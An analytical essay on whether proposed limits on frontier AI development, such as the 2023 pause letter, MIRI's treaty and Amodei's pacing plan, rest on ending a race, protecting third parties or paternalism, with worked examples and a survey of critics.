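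Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, whose signatories described laboratories "locked in" a race to build digital minds that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand. "Locked in" suggests that the laboratories were trapped, though the complaint is mainly about what they were building. The signatories had some evidence that one laboratory in the race wanted a common limit. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning the computing power used to train new models. The signatories quoted this and replied that the time had come.

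MIRI's phrase about trust explains why the treaty needs inspections. But the treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and MIRI would presumably want the treaty just as much if both states were eager to race.

Amodei mentions the race to the bottom when he explains how Anthropic tries to counteract it by example, which he calls a race to the top. He gives a different reason for not relying on voluntary restraint, which is that one careless company could endanger the public. Mathur also reports this argument in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*.

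The word "race" doesn't reliably indicate a coordination argument. Defending his bill, Sanders said that people "racing towards a cliff" should hit the brakes, but a driver racing towards a cliff should brake even with no other car in sight. The preamble to the October statement is similarly ambiguous, since it objects to a "rush" to superintelligence, and one company could rush by itself.

The only possible entry in the column for people's own choices is Amodei's remark that full recursive self-improvement would be ill-advised, but the danger he sees in it extends well beyond the companies. None of the reasons in the table is that customers enjoy AI too much or can't judge what is good for them.

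The desire for a say in the decision is a reason that doesn't fit any column. The 2023 signatories objected to leaving decisions about society's future to "unelected tech leaders", and the October statement requires public support as well as safety. Both could apply even to a superintelligence that was certain to be harmless. Residents might reasonably object to a company that rebuilt their town's main square without asking, even if the new square was nicer. This reason comes closest to third-party protection, because the people who want a say are outside the companies, but they object to being left out rather than to being injured.

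None of the five limits would end merely because the competitors trusted each other. The 2023 pause, the October prohibition, the treaty and Amodei's thresholds all depend on safety. His waiting period ends after a set number of days unless an agency extends it, so it would suit a truce as well as a safety check.

### If there were only one developer

If only one company could build frontier AI, there would be no race. Any argument that still supported a limit in that case would not depend on ending a race.

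If there were only one AI developer, the case for the October statement would be just as strong. That developer could still build an uncontrollable superintelligence, and the signatories would still want scientific agreement and public support before it was built. The case for MIRI's treaty would also survive, because the "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a company with no competitors. But most of the treaty's provisions would be unnecessary. The developer's own government could impose the halt, and no one would have to count chips in other countries or persuade two rival powers to accept inspection.

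If AI developers were not racing each other, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter would still have its main argument, that nobody should build powerful systems without good grounds for confidence in them. Its point near the end, that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, doesn't depend on competition either. But the letter would no longer have to ask for a pause that included all key developers, and OpenAI's remark about an agreement between the most advanced projects would be irrelevant.

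The Commerce Department's order bound only one developer, Anthropic. That would have been an odd way to end a race, since OpenAI and Google could have used the time to get ahead. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well, so the government may have been trying to treat the two companies alike. Either way, the stated concern was what might happen if the models were available, which doesn't depend on how many companies make them.

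Amodei's principles depend on a race to different degrees. A lone company's model could still help someone build a biological weapon, so the risk assessments, tests and thresholds would all still have a purpose. Embedded evaluators would still be useful for finding unsafe practices. In September, however, Amodei called them "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments", and they would lose that purpose if a company had no rivals to reassure about its pace.

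Amodei's choice of thresholds also makes his plan less like a truce. In September he considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, which would slow careful and careless companies alike, much as an arms treaty limits each side's missiles. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he thought limits on computing power might be easier to evade than tests of how a model behaves. A regulator would have the same reason to stop a company that failed to meet a threshold even if that company had no competitors.

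The waiting period is the hardest of the five principles to judge. It is partly meant to give researchers time to assess a new model, which they would need whether or not the company had rivals. But a company without rivals could wait 90 days without losing customers. If it would do so voluntarily, then the law is needed now because of the race, even though the model's danger would exist without one.

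Having no rivals doesn't necessarily make a company patient, as Fudenberg and Koh's model can illustrate. In the earlier example, two firms facing a 4% yearly hazard both preferred pacing to racing. If one firm is removed and the other numbers from the mild rivalry stay the same, the remaining firm no longer loses profits to a rival's progress and keeps the full benefit of its own. Its profits grow by 10% a year if it races and by 5% if it paces. The table shows the value of each course as a multiple of current annual profit.

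| At a hazard of 4% a year | Racing | Pacing | What a firm prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival firms | 11.1 | 13.3 | Pacing, if the other paces |
| One firm alone | 1/(0.10 − 0.10 + 0.04) = 25 | 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20 | Racing |

The lone firm would prefer pacing only if the hazard exceeded 5%. These numbers are invented, and a real monopolist might be lazier or more cautious. Still, a company can go too fast even without competitors, because it gets the profits while other people bear most of the harm. A law that slowed the lone firm at a hazard of 4% would override the firm's preference, so the law's defenders would need to appeal to the safety of everyone else.

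Anthropic's delay to its next model also has aims that don't depend on rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A thief might want the weights even if no other company were racing.

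Some critics who think Amodei's plan is too weak also base their case on the danger of AI. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the plan would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" on self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so a company could continue dangerous work with official approval. A regulator supervising only one company would have the same problem. The objection therefore favours a broader halt over a system of tests, without relying on any claim about what those in the race want.

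### Five developers under one rule

The single-developer question tests the reasons for a proposal, but a proposal with good reasons can still affect each developer differently. Suppose five companies build all the world's frontier AI, and a legislature is considering a 90-day waiting period for each new model.

- A would wait 90 days whatever the others did.
- B, C and D would each wait if all the others did, but not otherwise.
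- E would race even if the others waited, and would rather have no rule than a rule that bound everybody.

E is therefore a true holdout, unlike a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would welcome the rule.

Without a rule, only A waits. B, C and D might all be willing to wait, but they race because E does. With the rule, all five wait. The rule is redundant for A, which would have waited anyway, although A may be glad that its competitors have slowed down. It is a coordinating limit for B, C and D, which get the joint restraint they wanted, and it overrides E.

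The three willing companies can't get what they want unless the law binds E, but their need for the law doesn't mean E has agreed to it. Someone has to give E a reason. The convenience of B, C and D is a rather weak one, as the other workers' convenience was for the worker in Mill's factory who needed the tenth hour's pay. Danger to the public would be a much stronger reason. So even here, where three of the five companies want the rule for themselves, its defenders need to appeal to the protection of third parties to justify binding E.

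If B, C and D each required only that A and the other two wait too, the four could make an agreement without E, antitrust law permitting, and no one would be overridden. Whether the rule has to override anybody therefore depends on how many others B, C and D each require to wait with them. A survey asking only whether they favour a slowdown wouldn't measure this.

Counting companies gives a firm with a few thousand chips as much weight as one with a million. To estimate how much AI development a rule slows in line with the developers' wishes and how much against them, it makes more sense to weight companies by computing power. Suppose first that E has 50% of the computing power, while A has 5%, B 10%, C 15% and D 20%. Then suppose that E has only 5%, while A has 30%, B 25%, and C and D 20% each.

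Now the legislature replaces the waiting period with a pause. If C values the added safety from universal pacing at 5 and the lost business at 3, it gains 2 and supports the rule. A pause raises the safety benefit to 7 but the lost business to 9, so C would lose 2. C sees the same danger as before but doesn't think the extra safety is worth the extra lost business. If D has similar figures, both withdraw their support. The example assumes that A would pause alone and that B would still stop if everybody else did.

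| Rule and method of counting | Redundant | Coordinating | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, one company one vote | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Pacing, E is a giant | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Pacing, E is small | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Pause, one company one vote | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Pause, E is a giant | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Pause, E is small | 30% | 25% | 45% |

For the same five companies, the coordinating share ranges from 10% to 65%. Four of the five would accept the rule, but the fifth, which owns half the industry's computing power, would be held back against its will. Supporters and opponents of pacing can therefore both cite accurate figures.

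The rule overrides a small E just as much as a large one, so the weights don't change what E is owed. They do affect whether the law has to bind E at all. If the danger comes from the most capable systems and E is far behind, a legislature could exempt E until it approached the frontier. Exempting a large E that was already there would defeat the purpose of the rule.

In the real debate, people often cite support for pacing AI development as support for pausing it. Amodei resembles C, since he wants a common speed limit but rejects a pause. Quoting his essays to defend a pause is like counting C's support after C has withdrawn it. The coordination argument can justify the law to C and D up to the strictness they would choose for everyone, but a stricter law needs another argument.

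### How much of the case is coordination

The main reason for a limit in these five texts is danger to other people. The goal of ending a race mainly affects the form the limit takes, which is why the 2023 signatories addressed every laboratory and why MIRI's treaty needs inspectors. If there were only one developer, there would still be a reason for all five limits, but some would no longer need many of their provisions.

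Coordination matters most for the waiting period, which companies might want but be unable to carry out alone, and least for an indefinite halt. Supporters of a halt would like the racers to want one too, because a treaty would be easier to negotiate, but they don't think the decision is up to the racers.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published one that combines the two reasons in much the same way. According to Parekh, they call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would raise those limits only as safeguards are shown to work. The limits are shared because OpenAI has rivals, but raising them depends on evidence of safety. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman propose no government enforcement, so their plan would have trouble with a company like E.

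Public texts are an imperfect record of why people want something. A one-sentence statement can attract thousands of signatures because it leaves out most of what the signatories disagree about, and some of them may have signed mainly to end the race. People can also act differently from what they argue in an essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft that, as Common Dreams describes it, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, Amodei's reasons may be good but not be the reasons Anthropic acts on.

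The result also depends on which texts were chosen. If the five had included a rule limiting adults' hours with companion chatbots instead of the Commerce Department's order, the column for people's own choices would no longer be almost empty. Because the texts were chosen for their variety, they can't show what share of all AI proposals rests on coordination. But the October statement doesn't mention rivals at all, which is enough to refute the claim that the case for stopping AI is always about ending a race.

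## When the charge of paternalism hits its target

The leading proposals for limiting AI rarely appeal to the good of the people they restrict, so a critic who calls them paternalistic may be attacking an argument nobody has made. Few critics call them that. Of fourteen published criticisms of AI limits, five clearly complain that someone is making choices that belong to other people, and only one of those five uses the word "paternalistic". The other nine mostly object to who would gain power from a limit.

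### Fourteen criticisms

The European Conservative applies the word "paternalism" to a whole "AI safety" movement and gives as an example a research partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes. *Blocking Your AI Access*, an essay about requiring identification to use AI, complains that regulation always starts from "the state knowing best". *When Gatekeepers Panic* compares restrictions on open models to the campaign against Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, and objects to executives who tell Congress that such models pose risks "the public cannot handle".

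Adam Thierer argues for permissionless innovation, the idea that innovators should not need prior approval. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the precautionary alternative the "mother, may I" approach. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early version of the paternalism charge in a 2023 manifesto. According to Fortune (2023), he blamed the "thought police" for holding AI back and dismissed fears about hate speech and misinformation as part of a moral panic.

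The other nine criticisms come close to a charge of paternalism but don't make it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should restrict open models only when they have good evidence. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that safety rules could concentrate power. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that a government able to delay new models could also influence how they describe the world. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, say that a halt to construction "rations progress through politics".

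Several writers distrust the companies that asked for pacing. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes smaller competitors who fear a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage, and Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls an agreed pace a cartel. Karpf's *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* both call for stronger oversight than the industry would design for itself. The commentator in The New Indian Express also complains on behalf of countries outside the race between America and China.

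| Criticism | Limit attacked | People overridden, in the critic's view | Are they the ones bound? | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Approval before innovation | Innovators | Yes | Third-party protection |
| Fortune, on Andreessen | Guardrails against social harm | Developers and users | Yes, users through developers | Third-party protection |
| *When Gatekeepers Panic* | Restrictions on downloadable models | Ordinary people | Yes, they lose access | Third-party protection |
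| AI Frontiers | Precautionary limits on open models | Open developers | Yes | Third-party protection |
| *Blocking Your AI Access* | Identity checks | Users | Yes | People's own good |
| The European Conservative | Government control of what AI says and does | The public | Through developers | Power |
| *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* | Rules that centralise power | People outside the centre | Some of them | Power |
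| *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* | Release delays requested by the White House | Users | Through developers | Power |
| Koopman and Frazier | Halt to data-centre construction | Anyone who wants more AI | Builders are | Power |
| NPR | Industry-wide freeze | Smaller AI companies | Yes | Capture |
| Il Foglio | Agreed pace of development | Start-ups and customers | Start-ups may be, customers are not | Capture |
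| Karpf | Pacing designed by the industry | The public | No | Capture |
| The Tribune | Pacing designed by the industry | The public | No | Capture |
| The New Indian Express | Pacing combined with chip controls | Countries behind the leaders | Yes, by the chip controls | Sovereignty |

Of the fourteen objections, four are aimed at limits that protect third parties, one is aimed at a limit that overrides people for their own good, and nine are really about capture, unequal power or sovereignty. None describes a coordinating limit as paternalistic. Five explicitly make the charge of paternalism, and three of those are aimed at limits that protect third parties.

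The sample is not representative. Most of the texts come from American outlets or personal newsletters. Only two come from newspapers in a poorer country, India, and African or Latin American critics might complain of paternalism much more often. The sorting depends on judgment. *Blocking Your AI Access* also warns of political repression, so someone else could put it in the power group, which would leave no example of a limit imposed for people's own good.

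Two well-known opponents of slowing AI development aren't in the count because they mainly argue that it can't be done. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, the economist Cowen (2026) warns that America's enemies will not slow down. *The Future Cannot Be Paused*, an account of a conversation with the investor Ben Horowitz, says that economic and geopolitical incentives make a pause impossible. Both may be right, but a limit can be unworkable without being paternalistic. Cowen also doesn't oppose all intervention. The Cato Institute lists him among the signatories of a statement that calls for "incentives, guardrails and institutions" to steer AI.

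### Where the charge is right

*Blocking Your AI Access* has the strongest grounds for charging paternalism, because identity checks may restrict the same people they are supposed to protect. The essay cites Britain's ban on social media for children under 16 and predicts that governments will use identity checks for AI too.

Suppose a law requires chatbot users to prove their age and bars anyone under 16. It overrides a 15-year-old's choice for her own good. Most people accept this from a legislature, as they do from a parent, because they doubt that a child's choice is voluntary enough. Paternalism on these grounds is called soft paternalism. An adult who has to show a passport can complain about losing some privacy, but not about paternalism, because the law takes his privacy to protect children.

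Suppose the law also stops chatbots from telling verified adults how to fast for two weeks, because some of those adults would hurt themselves. An adult who knows the danger and wants to fast anyway is like the motorcyclist who would rather ride without a helmet. The charge is entirely correct here, so the law's defenders have to argue for hard paternalism.

The case is less clear if a company itself chooses to refuse such questions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether the people who set an AI's constraints coerce users who don't endorse them. It argues that the AI would be only the means by which its makers might coerce users, and that whether they actually do also depends on background conditions. One obvious condition is whether users can go elsewhere. A user whose chatbot won't discuss fasting can open another, unless the law makes all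 of them refuse.

### Where it misses

*When Gatekeepers Panic* describes an open model as "a tool that answers questions", which makes restricting it sound like restricting reading, but some answers help people hurt others. Suppose ten million people download a model and one in a million uses it to attack a hospital's computers. A ban takes the model away from 9,999,990 people who would have harmed nobody. They may resent losing it, much as innocent passengers resent airport searches, but the ban is meant to protect the patients, and nobody is claiming to know better than the users what is good for them.

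The people who lose access still deserve a justification, and AI Frontiers proposes a sensible standard for it. Powerful open models should be legal by default, and governments should restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and they can't reduce that risk more cheaply. If the ten attackers could get the same help from a model that is already on thousands of computers, the ban would not protect the hospitals. This is a much better objection than the charge of paternalism because it concerns whether the ban achieves its purpose.

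The only author to use the word doesn't quite describe paternalism either. According to The European Conservative, governments police what AI says "under the guise of protecting us" when they really want control. A paternalist, as Dworkin defines one, sincerely believes that interfering will do the other person good. An official who only pretends to believe this is a censor. Evidence that adults cope might persuade well-meaning officials who underestimate them. It wouldn't persuade a censor, though courts and free-speech law might stop him.

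The complaint from India is about sovereignty. The New Indian Express points out that every measure Amodei's essay proposes for slowing China would also slow a country in third place, such as India. Stopping an Indian company from buying chips does override its choice, but for America's security, not for the company's own good. India might accept the same restriction if it had helped to negotiate the terms and its companies could still buy some chips. That would not satisfy someone who objected to paternalism, because their objection is that adults should be left alone.

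The Il Foglio article comes closest to attacking a coordinating limit. It accepts that no company can slow down alone without losing customers, calls this "the prisoner's dilemma in its purest form", and says an agreed pace is the textbook solution. It then rejects that solution because of the cartel objection. It also distinguishes promises that bind only the company making them from standards that bind its competitors, but some competitors may want the standards too.

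It isn't surprising that critics of pacing talk about cartels and not paternalism, since the chief executives of several leading companies publicly asked for the slowdown. A critic who suspects these executives of wanting it too much can hardly complain that the government would be forcing it on them.

### Experts who decide for everyone

The paternalism charge becomes more serious if a small group of experts decides what risk whole populations may run and calls the result coordination. Andreessen made the charge crudely, accusing "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers". But someone who thinks most AI researchers are sincere and competent can still ask what entitles them to choose for several billion people.

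Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal to which the charge might apply. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Choosing such a date requires both a forecast and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence would carry an 8% chance of catastrophe in 2028 and that safety research halves the risk every four years.

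| Year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 8% |
| 2032 | 4% |
| 2036 | 2% |
| 2040 | 1% |

Everyone could accept this forecast and still disagree about when to go ahead. Someone willing to take a 4% risk should want to go ahead in 2032, while someone willing to take only a 1% risk should want to wait until 2040. AI researchers may know much more than other people about the figures in the table, but they don't know better which row those people should prefer.

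Some people would choose to develop superintelligence early. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing it would be worse than running a moderate existential risk. AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, wolajacy claims, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and research, and the work would be hard to restart. This is why wolajacy doesn't want a joint pause, even if every company and country kept to it.

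A delay would be paternalistic towards wolajacy only if its defenders said that wolajacy was foolish to accept the gamble. Most instead point to people like wolajacy's neighbour, who has not accepted the gamble but would also die if it failed.

This is a good answer to the word "paternalism", but it doesn't address the worry about experts. The usual remedy for paternalism is to let each person choose, but any year chosen for wolajacy also applies to the neighbour.

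Leaving the companies alone also lets a few people decide for everyone. During the argument over the 2023 open letter, Time's *There Is Only One Question That Matters with AI* asked whether private corporations should be allowed to run uncontrolled experiments on the entire population. It cited a 2012 Facebook experiment that, by its account, made 155,000 people sad without their knowledge. The Tribune similarly objects to companies alone deciding "how much risk our societies should accept". If a few experts shouldn't choose a date for everyone, neither should a few chief executives, who do choose when there is no limit. But this reply doesn't give the experts any authority, because it shows only that the executives lack it too.

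*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This would meet the objection fairly directly, because experts could tell the members how the risk changes from year to year, and the members could decide how much of it to accept. Their decision still wouldn't amount to everyone's consent, just as a majority of Grill's patients can't consent to an operation on the rest. But anyone who disagreed would at least have been outvoted by people with no special stake in the industry.

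Not all critics of hasty regulation would welcome more public control. Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* describes a conversation in which the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni said he was terrified of what the democratic process does when fear leads it to regulate something people don't understand. He wanted "good solutions, not popular ones". Etzioni does think AI needs regulation, and frightened voters can support bad laws. But somebody has to decide which solutions are good, and if voters don't, the charge of expert rule applies to his position as much as to the AI Futures Project's.

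The experts' worst mistake would be to choose a date themselves and call it coordination. That would misdescribe the position of wolajacy and of any company that thinks the risk is already low enough. A group that honestly said "we think this is too dangerous to other people" would have to defend its estimate of the danger, and it would skip that defence by saying "coordination" instead.

### When advocates call it coordination

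Advocates of limits make the opposite mistake when they say the racers want a rule that some of them would rather not have. Amodei comes close to this in his September essay when he claims that developers lose no commercial advantage by slowing down together. That may be true of companies level with Anthropic, but it is much less convincing for companies behind it.

David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model today would dominate the market. He evidently prefers the race, which gives the institute at least a chance of catching up. Amodei has not proposed a total freeze, so Bellamy is objecting to something stricter than the September plan. But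 a freeze would still bind the institute against its will, however many of its larger competitors wanted one.

The other companies quoted by NPR are harder to classify. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst objected to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown", which leaves open whether he would also object to a public one. Perplexity said only that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. It would be careless to count either as an opponent of every common limit, or to count every signatory of the employees' letter as a supporter of a pause.

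Advocates have a good reply to Bellamy, which is to propose a ceiling instead of a freeze. A freeze stops every developer where it stands, so the institute would stay six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. A ceiling at the level of today's best models would at first stop only the leaders. If the institute kept improving at the leaders' former speed, it would catch up in about six months and might then prefer the ceiling to the race. It would still have fewer chips and customers than OpenAI, a disadvantage that Frosst also mentions. The ceiling might also lose the support of some leaders, since it would take away the lead that a freeze preserves.

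Even a company that sincerely wants joint restraint may not want a law if nobody can check compliance with it. The New Indian Express compares AI limits to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. A data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

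A similar problem arises between countries. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", so its supporters can't yet describe it as coordination with China. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI won't escape human control. Such an agreement would be closer to coordination, but it could still override companies in both countries, and it would need the cooperation of any third country able to build such models.

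Some advocates avoid the mistake by not claiming that the companies agree. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the Commerce Department's June order because it showed that a government can stop an AI company, though he thought the government's reason was poor. He didn't pretend that Anthropic had wanted the order, so he has to justify it by the danger to everyone else, as he would anyway.

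In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Aaron Regunberg defends a moratorium on different grounds. He says it "isn’t the end goal" but the only leverage the public has to force democratic control of AI, because companies are building data centres faster than anyone can write rules for them. His argument works only if the companies don't want the moratorium, since companies that were glad to stop building would have no reason to make concessions to start again. A moratorium meant to pressure companies therefore can't also be a coordinating limit for them.
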